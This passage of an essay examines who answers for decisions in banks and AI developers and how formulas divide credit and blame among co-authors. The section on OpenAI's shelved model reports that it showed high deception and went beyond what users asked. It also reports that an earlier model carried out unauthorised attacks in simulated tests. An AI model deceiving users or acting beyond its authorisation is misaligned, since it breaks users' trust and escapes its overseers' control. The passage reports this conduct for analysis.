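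When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving people's behaviour. The firms were describing their own industry to their own regulator, which weakens the evidence. The survey also doesn't show whether banks now make fewer serious mistakes. Regulators have fined very few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that it is hard to prove a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

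In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed a lighter version of these rules, intended to halve the burden on firms, with fewer posts needing approval in advance. They also proposed giving firms up to six months to submit an updated statement of responsibilities. This would save some paperwork, but after a reorganisation the regulator's records might name the wrong person for half a year.

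### Who answers at AI developers

The closest European equivalent for AI is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the code's measure on responsibility, which requires signatories to define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and responds to incidents, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance that the work is adequate. Signatories must divide these duties among the board, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or outside auditors they have.

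This resembles the British map of responsibilities, but the measure assigns duties to levels of an organisation. A company could satisfy it by giving a duty to a committee, and outsiders would still not have the name of a person responsible for it.

Since 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation or content-generating algorithms could influence public opinion to register those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and to name the person responsible for algorithm security. The public register lists the company and the algorithm but not that person, so someone harmed by the algorithm cannot use it to find out who is responsible.

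Developers also describe their own arrangements in their safety policies. The table draws on the policies that METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Who makes or approves the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Cohere | The chief scientist, on the chief executive's behalf |
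| Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" |
| Meta | "A leadership team" |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee |

Cohere's arrangement is the clearest, because one office has the final say on whether a product is safe enough for customers. Meta's is the least clear, because readers can't tell who belongs to the leadership team or whether any member can stop a release alone. Anthropic announced in 2024 that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would be Responsible Scaling Officer, so both the office and its holder are publicly known. Staff could also report breaches of the scaling policy to that officer anonymously, which gave the officer a source of information besides the managers who wanted to release the model.

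These policies change often. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes a later Anthropic policy built around regular risk reports, executive approval and outside review.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, gives the most detail about how advice reaches the person who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designated person, makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. But the chief executive's side appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, so a member who often recommends delay may not be reappointed. The framework doesn't name the members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out when the framework was published.

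OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers compliance with EU and Californian law, makes companies responsible instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, answers for it in the EU. The framework's list of who may propose changes to it does include individual posts, such as the Head of Preparedness. By August, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A British bank that did this would have to tell its regulator which senior managers now had those duties.

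### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The public therefore learned the reason from a named person with a relevant job.

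OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to scrap Astra 6.1, or whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designated person has the final say. The Safety Advisory Group may not have had a formal role, because its job under the framework is to assess dangers in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI that improves itself, and a tendency to deceive users doesn't fit neatly into any of these. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the decision simply to OpenAI.

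Few people need to know who made a company's decision when it is cautious and most observers welcome it. Knowing would matter more for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. Jackson also reports that, on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Somebody accepted whatever risk OpenAI knew about when it released that model, but the public can't tell who did or what they had seen.

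On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for training rather than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without a safety case, a structured written argument about the run's risks. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the senior leader in charge of the run would be directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in performance reviews. A colleague would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team would have to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run.

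OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into practice. They come closer to making a named officer responsible than its release rules do, because they give particular posts the power to stop a run and record the objections that the holders of those posts have read. But if three people can each veto a run, all three have approved any run that goes ahead, and each can later say that the other two saw no problem. The British rule for shared posts would address this by making each of them answer for the whole decision.

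Jackson objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that companies under commercial pressure shouldn't decide whether their own models are safe enough. Some users reacted to the shelving by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. A government regulator with the power to block releases might well be better, but it would still need someone at the company to answer its questions. British bank regulators rely on senior managers for this.

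### Ignorance, caution and scapegoats

A named officer can most easily fail by knowing too little. Thousands of people may work on a model, and the officer who approves it will understand only a fraction of what they did. Executives who certify accounts often deal with this by asking the managers below them to sign similar certificates first. Peter could have asked Wen to certify which languages she had tested and Ines to certify which ones the filter covered, and comparing their answers would have revealed the gap. But if Peter filed the certificates without reading them, they could become a way of passing the blame down.

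Relying on signed assurances works only if somebody below the officer knows the answer. In the fifty-hospital trial, the guarantor would have received a sincere assurance from every hospital even though the hospitals had no common definition of a side effect. A guarantor who takes part from the start can insist on a common definition, but one who joins at the end can only refuse to sign. The same applies to AI, which is a good reason to name the officer before training begins rather than a week before launch.

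A more serious worry is that officers will become too cautious, because they bear much of the blame for a bad release and get little of the benefit from a good one. Suppose a release would bring $20 million in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so the release looks well worth making. But suppose the officer would get a $5,000 bonus for the release and lose $1 million if it went wrong. His expected loss is $10,000, twice his bonus, so he decides against the release.

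A test of reasonable steps changes this calculation. If careful checking reduced Peter's chance of punishment after a failure to one in ten, his expected loss would fall to $1,000 and he would approve the release. The test therefore has to be predictable, since an officer who can't tell what will count as reasonable will act as if nothing does. Some evidence from business generally supports the worry that liability makes officers too cautious. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, found that several measures of risk-taking fell at American companies after the Act, compared with companies elsewhere. They thought greater liability for directors and officers was probably one of several reasons. At AI companies, where competition strongly encourages early release, some extra caution from the person who signs might be welcome.

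The objection I find hardest to answer is that the officer makes a convenient scapegoat. A company could give the title to someone with no real power, dismiss that person after a failure and change nothing else. Formal authority may not be enough either. If the officer could be fired for stopping a release, the company could still blame the officer for a release that no one could safely have stopped.

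The British regime offers some protection, because a regulator approves each appointment and can ask whether the statement of responsibilities matches the person's actual authority. The regulators also fined TSB itself, about 600 times as much as Abarca, so the bank could not escape responsibility by blaming its chief information officer. An AI company could also let the officer report directly to the board, require the board's consent for a dismissal, and publish the reasons whenever somebody overrules the officer. Under that last rule, a chief executive who released the chatbot against Peter's advice would answer for it instead of Peter.

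## Can shares of credit and responsibility be calculated?

A chief executive who overrules Peter and releases the chatbot seems more responsible for what follows than Peter, and Peter seems more responsible than an engineer who had no say. It is harder to say how much more. For decades, researchers have proposed formulas for dividing credit among authors, and computer scientists have more recently proposed similar ones for responsibility. If the formulas worked, people could settle some arguments about joint work by arithmetic.

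### Three ways to count names

Full counting gives every author of a paper one credit. Researchers use it whenever they count the papers on a CV, and most analyses of publication data use it too, according to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015). Fractional counting divides one credit equally, so each of N authors gets 1/N.

Harmonic counting also divides one credit, but gives more of it to people near the front of the byline. The author in position i gets

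(1/i) / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Suppose the drug trial's byline lists the clinician first, then the student, the statistician and the head of department. With four authors, the denominator is about 2.083. The clinician gets 1/2.083, or 48% of the credit, the student 24%, the statistician 16% and the head 12%.

Hodge and Greenberg suggested harmonic counting in 1981, and *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit* (Hagen, 2008) revived it. Hagen objects that full counting creates more credit than there are papers and gives the person who did the most work the same credit as the person who did the least. Fractional counting solves only the first problem. The choice of rule can matter a good deal to individuals. When Hagen used harmonic counting to recalculate the h-index of 20 scientists at a Norwegian faculty, 16 scores changed, and one professor's fell from 20 to 10. (A researcher has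 an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.)

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, wanted to divide credit equally among authors (fractional counting) to deter padding. He called giving each author full credit (full counting) "coining false brownie points", in a passage quoted in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*. Critics often object that equal division assumes equal contributions, but *What Is Wrong With the Current Evaluative Bibliometrics?* points out that full counting makes the same assumption. Critics also say that equal division discourages collaboration, to which the 2015 paper on counting methods replies that one could just as well call fractional counting neutral and full counting an unfair bonus for collaboration.

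These are only the best-known rules, and *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reviews many more. Some exist because a position in the byline means different things in different fields. In biomedicine the last place often goes to a senior researcher, so Hagen lets the first and last authors count equally, and *Authorship Weightage Algorithm for Academic Publications* describes a web tool with a similar option. With Hagen's adjustment, the head of department, who only read the final draft, would get 36%, three times the head's share without it. The clinician would also get 36%, the student 16% and the statistician 12%.

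### Dividing one report among 3,295 people

Full counting gives one credit to each of the 3,295 people listed on Google's report on Gemini 2.5, the same as if each had written a paper alone. Fractional counting divides a single credit equally, so each person gets about 0.03% of it. Harmonic counting gives the first person about 11.5% of the credit and the last 0.0035%, which is 3,295 times less.

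The harmonic figures mean nothing, because the formula assumes that people who did more are listed earlier. Hagen looked for signs of alphabetical or random order in the Norwegian sample and found none, but Google calls its order random. In a random order everyone has the same chance of each position, so harmonic counting gives everyone the same expected share as fractional counting and leaves the actual shares to chance. The first 43 names aren't in random order, but their order doesn't show who did more either. Their initials spell a message, which the researcher David Ha noticed, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Harmonic counting would give those 43 people just over half of all the credit for Gemini 2.5.

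Alphabetical lists have the same defect. Harmonic counting would rank Georges Aad among the most productive physicists at CERN because his name comes first alphabetically. In fields that normally list authors alphabetically, a departure from that order can still be informative. If Young comes before Adams, Young probably did more. *Inferring Authors’ Relative Contributions to Publications from the Order of Their Names* (Gerchak, 2020) proposes turning such clues into shares by choosing the most even division that fits them. This wouldn't help with Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V4, because their lists are alphabetical within each group.

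Meta's list for Llama 3 does at least show roughly how long people worked. Core contributors worked for at least two thirds of the project, and the others for at least a fifth. If everyone Language Log counted is weighted by the minimum for their group, each core contributor gets 0.32% of the credit and each of the others gets 0.10%. But many people will have worked longer than the minimum, and the engineer who saved the training run in two months still gets no credit.

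Job titles are no easier to convert into shares. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, lists four co-leads for infrastructure and one lead for safety. If every area received equal credit, divided evenly among its leaders, the safety lead would get four times as much as each infrastructure co-lead. But the list doesn't show that the areas mattered equally, and a different weighting would produce different shares.

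### A rule meant to discourage padding

Khan and Tozal want to reduce the rewards of authorship abuse without investigating individual papers. They use the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. An author's credit is one divided by the Fibonacci number for their position in the author list. The first two authors get a whole credit each, the third gets a half, the fourth a third and the fifth a fifth. A paper's total credit never exceeds about 3.36, however many authors it has.

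| Rule | Credit for the four authors of the drug trial | First of 3,295 names | Last of 3,295 names | Total for 3,295 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,295 |
| Fractional | 0.25 each | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 0.48, 0.24, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.000035 | 1 |
| Fibonacci (Khan and Tozal) | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.33 | 1 | Practically 0 | 3.36 |

Khan and Tozal tried the rule on the Google Scholar profiles of 4,700 researchers and calculated each person's average credit per paper. Two psychologists, each with 74 papers, scored 0.95 and 0.48, which means the second was usually further down the byline. Khan and Tozal suggest benchmarks of 0.61 for institutions that don't focus on research and 0.72 for those that do.

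About 19% of all the researchers scored below 0.61, but 81% of the biologists did. When Khan and Tozal moved the last author of every paper to the front, the figure for biologists dropped to 41.5%, so nearly half of the biologists' low scores depended on the convention of listing the senior author last. Khan and Tozal take the remaining low scores as a sign that biologists often do play supporting roles. They would like all fields to list authors by contribution, and their rule works only if fields do so.

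It is less clear that the rule would stop people from adding names. Under fractional counting, a fifth author on the drug trial would cut everyone else's share from 25% to 20%, but under the Fibonacci rule, a name added at the end would leave the others' credit unchanged. The new author would get only a fifth of a credit, so gift authorship would be worth less than it is now. But a head of department influential enough to take second place would get a whole credit and push the student down to a half.

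### Inferring credit from what people cite

In *Collective credit allocation in science*, Shen and Barabási (2014) ignore the order of names and infer credit from later citations. If researchers who cite a paper also tend to cite other work by one of its authors, they probably see the paper as part of that person's work.

The method starts with all the later papers that cite the one in question. It then finds everything else those papers cite, and treats each of these co-cited works as a vote for its authors. A vote counts more if the two works often appear in the same reference list. The credit of author i is

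cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × sⱼ

where sⱼ is the number of later papers that cite work j together with the original paper, and Aᵢⱼ is author i's equal share of work j. The original paper also votes, with a weight equal to its number of citations. Dividing each author's credit by the total gives the shares.

Suppose ten papers cite the drug trial. Its four authors split those ten votes equally, so each gets 2.5. Six of the ten papers also cite one the clinician wrote alone about the same drug, which gives the clinician another 6. Four of the ten cite a well-known paper on blood pressure that the head of department wrote with someone outside the team, and the head gets half of those votes, or 2. The four authors' votes total 18, so the clinician gets 47% of the credit, the head 25%, and the student and the statistician 14% each.

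Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author Nobel-winning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine. In 51 of them, or 81%, the laureates got the largest shares. Albert Fert, for instance, was third of nine authors on a 1988 physics paper and got 24% of the credit, while no other author got more than about 11%.

The method failed on one of the papers behind the 1997 physics prize. It gave Arthur Ashkin 40% of the credit and the laureate, Steven Chu, 24%, because researchers often cited the paper together with Ashkin's earlier work. When Shen and Barabási counted only co-cited papers published later, Chu's share was larger than Ashkin's. The method also failed on both papers behind the 2011 physics prize, where it ranked Alex Filippenko first. He had co-written both papers but led neither, and the prize went to other people.

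The discovery of pulsars, a case outside the test, raises a bigger doubt. Jocelyn Bell was a doctoral student when she noticed the first signal from a pulsar, and many researchers think she should have shared the 1974 Nobel Prize with her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The method gives Hewish 25% of the credit for the discovery paper and Bell 19%, slightly less than the third author. Shen and Barabási conclude that the Nobel committee's choice matched the scientific community's perception. They may be right, but that perception could have been unfair to Bell. A Nobel Prize is also a judgment by the scientific community, so the test mostly shows that two measures of reputation agree.

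Shen and Barabási state that their method measures perceived contributions, and they warn against using it alone for decisions about careers. The method puts young scientists at a disadvantage because citations take years to accumulate. *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022) compares the method with a model that can estimate who led a team before its paper accumulates citations. On 30 of the prize-winning papers, the model identified 31 of the 39 laureates, and Shen and Barabási's method identified 33.

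The data for this method come from citation databases, so AI developers need to publish only the names. But an engineer who has never written another paper would get only an equal share of the report's own votes, whatever they built. Demis Hassabis, whose name is on many famous papers, would probably rank near the top of the Gemini 2.5 list. The method can't divide credit for a system card without a byline, such as the one for GPT-5.5.

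### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. If people join a project one at a time, each can get credit for the value they add on joining. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ruth's training data alone would produce a model worth $6 million. Karim's reward rules are worth nothing without a model, but the two together produce one worth $12 million. If Ruth joins first, she adds $6 million and Karim adds the other $6 million. If Karim joins first, he adds nothing and Ruth adds all $12 million. Averaged over the two orders, Ruth's share is $9 million and Karim's is $3 million.

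For n people, the share of person i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out person i, |S| is the number of people in S, and v is the value a group could produce. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; people who never add anything get nothing; two people who always add the same amount get the same share; and a person's credit for two projects together is the sum of their credit for each. Under the second condition, honorary authors would get nothing, wherever they stood in the byline.

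But the formula requires the value of what every possible group would have produced. Four authors can form 15 groups, while the roughly 280 people on GPT-4's list can form about 10<sup>84</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer could randomly sample some of the orders in which people could join, but the calculation would still require the value of models that nobody built.

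Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) met the same obstacle in *From Citations to Contributions*, which divides the credit for a paper between its own ideas and the works it cites. The Shapley value would have required versions of the paper written with every possible selection of its references, so they instead had language models judge how much each section matters to the paper, and each paragraph to its section. If a section gets 40% of the credit and one of its paragraphs gets a quarter of that, the paragraph gets 10%. If half of the paragraph's share belongs to a passage about a tool from an earlier paper, that paper gets 5%. One could divide the credit for an AI report among people in a similar way if the developer recorded whose work each paragraph describes. But this could undercount some people's work, because a fault that took months to fix may get a single sentence in the report,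 or none.

AI developers can run some of the missing experiments by training a small model with and without a particular data set and comparing the results. This would measure the value of the data set rather than of Ruth's contribution, since somebody else might have chosen the same data if she had been ill. None of the contributor lists includes information that would let an outsider estimate what the system would have been like without a given person.

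Even with perfect data, fair credit can reward people for choosing a worse way to do a job, as *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves. Imagine that a free software library already does everything Karim's company needs. If he uses it, the product is worth $10 million, but he has added nothing, so his Shapley value is zero. If he writes his own inferior version, the product is worth only $1 million, but he gets all the credit, so he will choose this option if credit is what he wants.

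The same thing can happen under any rule that gives out exactly the total value, gives nothing to people who couldn't have contributed under any option, and meets a weaker form of Shapley's fourth condition. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. A rule that drops the fourth condition can avoid the loss by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed under any of the options. Karim would then get half the value either way, $5 million if he used the library and $500,000 if he ignored it. But if he ignored it, the library's authors would also get $500,000 for a product that doesn't contain their work. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare giving up the fourth condition to citations and lists of software dependencies, where people acknowledge relevant work without putting a number on it.

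### Five reviewers and a flawed release

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close a person came to deciding the outcome. The score is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this person's own choice decided the result. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice would matter only if five of the others had voted the other way, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six could have changed the result alone, so each scores 1. The five who voted against score 0.

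Suppose five reviewers, including Peter, all approve a flawed release. If any one of them could have blocked it, k is 0 and each scores 1. If blocking it required three objections, two others would have had to object before any one reviewer's objection could block it, so k is 2 and each scores 1/3.

The Shapley value gives each reviewer 1/5 in both cases. A reviewer's share is the fraction of all the orders in which the five could object, one at a time, where that reviewer's objection is the one that stops the release. That is the first objection when one is enough and the third when three are needed, and each reviewer comes first in a fifth of the orders and third in a fifth.

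| What could have stopped the release | Chockler and Halpern's score | Total | Shapley share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 1 each | 5 | 1/5 each | 1 |
| Any three reviewers | 1/3 each | 1 2/3 | 1/5 each | 1 |
| Peter alone, or any three of the other four | Peter 1, the others 1/3 each | 2 1/3 | Peter 3/5, the others 1/10 each | 1 |

The third row shows that the Shapley value reflects differences in authority. But it can't show how much power each reviewer had in absolute terms, because the shares must add up to one.

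That is reasonable for credit, since the people who hand it out can decide that each paper is worth one credit and divide it. Responsibility for a decision doesn't have to be divided this way. If the company adds a sixth reviewer who can also block releases, each person's Shapley share falls from 1/5 to 1/6, yet the first five can stop a release as easily as before. Chockler and Halpern's score stays at 1 for everyone, which matches the British rule for managers who share a post.

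The rule that makes everyone fully responsible is also the safer one here. Suppose each of the five reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw and objecting, independently of the others. About one flawed release in 3,000 gets through if a single objection is enough to block it, compared with about one in 17 if three are needed. But the single-objection rule also lets any overcautious reviewer block a good release.

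To calculate these scores, an outsider needs to know who approved the release and how many objections would have stopped it. AI developers publish only some of this information. Cohere's chief scientist, who has the final say, would score 1. The members of Meta's "leadership team" might score 1 or much less, but outsiders can't tell which. The score of an adviser in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on whether the chief executive would have followed the group's advice.

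### When responsibility does have to add up

Some consequences of a failure do come in fixed amounts. Suppose a court awards €60,000 to the family of the girl who got an adult dose from the pharmacy chatbot. A change to either Company B's training examples or Company C's website could have prevented the mistake, so both companies score 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. But the family shouldn't receive €60,000 from each. The Shapley value splits the award, so each company pays €30,000. In 2016, Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage from each person's act depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results fitted some existing court decisions.

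Friedenberg and Halpern think blame can be divided in the same way (*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, 2019). They imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Everyone overfishes because they expect the others to. No fisherman could have saved the fish by stopping alone, but the group is clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group, asking how much it could have reduced the risk by coordinating and what its members would have had to give up. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

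They illustrate this with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that lobbying would have raised that chance. Given these beliefs, the group's blame is 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this member's share is 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who would have found it easier to switch to yes gets 0.120. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, for not trying harder to persuade the rest.

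So responsibility can be made to add up if one first decides how much the group has. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that this isn't always possible. Nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from the carrots, because the flavour depends on how all the ingredients combine, and some collective failures may be similar. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would reject their condition that the members' shares add up to the group's blame. The Polish poisoning seems similar to the stew, because Wen's tests and Ines's filter were bad only in combination.

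### What a reviewer knew

Chockler and Halpern's score is a poor measure of blame because it doesn't depend on what people knew or intended. Suppose any one of the five reviewers could have blocked the release. Peter had read a report about the dangerous answers in Polish and approved the release anyway to secure a bonus. Olga asked about Polish and approved the release after a colleague showed her forged test results. Both score 1, but hardly anyone would blame them equally.

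Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure of responsibility, and offer a separate measure of blame that takes account of knowledge. A person's degree of blame is the average of their responsibility scores in all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten members, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

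In the reviewers' case, suppose Peter thought there was a 90% chance that the release was flawed and Olga thought there was a 1% chance. If both expected everyone else to approve, Peter's degree of blame is 0.9 and Olga's is 0.01. These scores are much closer to what most people would say. But a third reviewer who never opened the test results might also have thought the chance was 1%, and would get the same low score as Olga. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. A lawyer would argue that the court should consider what the doctor ought to have known. Applying that standard to the careless reviewer would raise their score, but somebody has to decide what a competent reviewer would have believed, because the formula doesn't determine it.

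Friedenberg and Halpern also consider what a person would have lost by acting differently, which lowers the blame of a reviewer who would have lost their job by objecting. This adds numbers that people can dispute. In the committee example, a member's blame rises from 0.073 to 0.125 if the member thought each colleague had a 40% rather than a 60% chance of voting yes, even when the vote and what the member would have lost by changing it stay the same. The score still leaves out motives, so a reviewer who wanted the bonus and one who sincerely thought the benefits outweighed the risk could get identical scores. An investigator could use the simple 1/(k + 1) score to decide whom to question first, but would have to read the reviewers' messages and interview them to find out who deserved the blame.

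## Are contribution records true, and how are they gamed?

An investigator who wants to know which reviewers had read the Polish test results must rely on what people remember and what they wrote down. The formulas for dividing credit and blame depend on the same evidence, as does any table of who did, checked and could have stopped each step of a release. Researchers have tested the contribution statements in scientific journals more than any other kind of record. Authors describe their own contributions in these statements, though often one author answers for the whole team, and editors can seldom check them.

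### Asking the same people twice

The *Croatian Medical Journal* tested contribution records by collecting them twice for 201 articles submitted in 2001 and 2002. Each article's corresponding author, who deals with the journal on the team's behalf, first ticked boxes for every author on a list of 11 possible contributions. Four to six weeks later, before anyone knew whether the journal would accept the article, all 919 authors filled in a blank copy of the form for themselves.

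About 70% of the corresponding authors changed at least one of their 11 answers about their own work. Someone with a 10% chance of changing each answer would change at least one about 69% of the time, so the rates for individual answers are more useful. Only 4% changed their answer about whether they had helped to conceive and design the study, but 20% changed their answer about whether they had drafted the article, which they were unlikely to have forgotten in six weeks.

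Another 21% changed their answer about whether they would guarantee the whole study's integrity. Ticking that box is a promise, so forgetting what happened during the research can't explain the change. The researchers who ran the test suspected that people were adjusting their answers to look good. If an editor had used the form to find a guarantor and asked again a month later, about one corresponding author in five would have given a different answer.

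In 69% of cases, a co-author's own form also differed in at least one box from the one the corresponding author had filled in for them. According to the corresponding authors, 28% of the 718 co-authors met the three ICMJE criteria in force at the time, compared with 41% according to the co-authors themselves. On 64 of the 201 articles, the corresponding author's form implied that nobody in the byline qualified as an author, which was possible because a missing tick beside "final approval" was enough to disqualify a person.

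This casts some doubt on the finding that 51% of health researchers had an honorary co-author. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* bases that figure on 15 surveys. Nine were of corresponding authors and five were of first authors, so the figure rests mostly on one author's account of their co-authors. In the Croatian test, 27% of the authors who failed the criteria on the corresponding author's form passed them on their own forms. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have done work the corresponding author never saw.

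### How the form changes the answer

The same journal also ran a randomised trial with 1,462 authors from 332 manuscripts. Some described their contributions in their own words, some ticked them on a list of 11, and some got a form that explained ICMJE's criteria and how many contributions each criterion required. *Quantification of Authors' Contributions and Eligibility for Authorship* describes a second randomised trial, which compared yes/no questions with a rating scale.

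| Trial | Form | Authors whose answers failed ICMJE's criteria | Manuscripts with at least one such author |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Own words | 54.7% | 83.0% |
| First | List of 11 boxes | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| First | Explains the criteria | 18.7% | 32.5% |
| Second | Yes/no questions | 64.7% | 82.8% |
| Second | Rating scale | 13.8% | 28.1% |

The forms were assigned at random, so the groups of authors had probably done similar work. The form alone made the share of unqualified authors about three times as large in the first trial and nearly five times as large in the second.

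The second trial's abstract concludes that rating scales may be more accurate, but a low figure for honorary authorship isn't evidence of that. A scale lets people claim a small contribution to a task for which they wouldn't have ticked "yes". *Author contributions to ecological publications* similarly says that forms that explain the criteria probably encourage authors to give the answers editors want. A journal can therefore report fewer honorary authors by changing its form. Neither trial had an independent record of what the authors had done, so nobody can say which form was most accurate.

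Authors don't always claim the roles they would need to qualify for authorship, though. *Prevalence of Honorary Authorship According to Different Authorship Recommendations*, by Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and colleagues, compared the CRediT entries of 629,046 authors in PLOS journals between 2017 and 2021 with the roles that each authorship rule requires. Based on their own entries, 34.8% of authors did not qualify under ICMJE's rule, compared with 3.6% under the looser rule of McNutt and colleagues, which doesn't require work on the text. The study couldn't check whether authors met the conditions on approval and accountability, because CRediT doesn't cover them.

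Most of the people who failed ICMJE's rule had therefore done research but not worked on the text. Only 1.3% of all the authors had supplied nothing but money or resources. A third of authors described roles that would disqualify them under ICMJE's rule, the best known, so they can't have been writing their entries to satisfy it. That is somewhat reassuring, but they may have been candid because little depended on what they wrote. If journals started to remove authors whose roles fell short, authors would probably all claim to have reviewed and edited the text.

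### Why people claim too much

John Lennon claimed to have written about 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney put his share at 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses their dispute to introduce overclaiming, in which people's estimates of their own shares add up to more than the whole. Scientists also overclaim. *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias* (Herz, Dan and colleagues, 2020) found that most authors overestimated their part in a paper, whatever their position in the byline. In an earlier study of psychology articles with three to six authors, coauthors' claimed shares added up to 140% on average.

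The main explanation is that people see all of their own work but only some of everyone else's. The statistician in the drug trial remembers every evening spent cleaning the data, but knows the student's months on the ward only as a spreadsheet that arrived by email. *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (Herschlag, 2020) compares this to sharing a flat, where people remember cleaning up after a roommate but may not notice when the roommate cleans up after them. People also tend to think of their colleagues as a single "they", according to Schroeder, so each additional colleague adds work that is easy to overlook.

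If that is right, overclaiming should get worse as groups grow. *Many hands make overlooked work* (Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, 2016) tested this in four studies. One extrapolated from the shares of work that first authors claimed on the psychology articles, which gave totals of 205% for three-author papers and 261% for six-author papers. These totals are probably too high, because first authors usually do the most work. Even the increase is hard to interpret, since a first author's real share may shrink more slowly than the team grows.

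An experiment with a more mundane task gives better evidence. At a science museum in Chicago, 339 visitors joined random groups of three or six and squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as often as they could in a minute. Each then estimated their own share of the group's total. The estimates added up to 104% in groups of three and 114% in groups of six, or 123% in groups of six whose members hadn't first estimated what the others had done. Few people's self-respect depends on squeezing a handgrip, so vanity is unlikely to explain the excess.

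Herschlag objects to Herz and colleagues that co-authors' contributions needn't add up to 100%. When one laboratory supplies a new technique and another supplies the biological question, neither could have made the discovery alone. This makes co-authors' claims hard to judge, as with the five reviewers who could each have stopped a release. The handgrip experiment avoids this difficulty because the squeezes do add up, and people still overclaimed their share.

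Memory isn't the whole explanation either. *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations* (Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang, 2023) put 291 people into online groups of three to solve a riddle by chat. Each participant then divided 100% of the credit among the three members with the chat transcript in front of them, and earned more for matching the ratings of outsiders who had read it. On average, participants gave themselves 51%. The outsiders may have missed some silent thinking, but the true average share in groups of three can only be a third.

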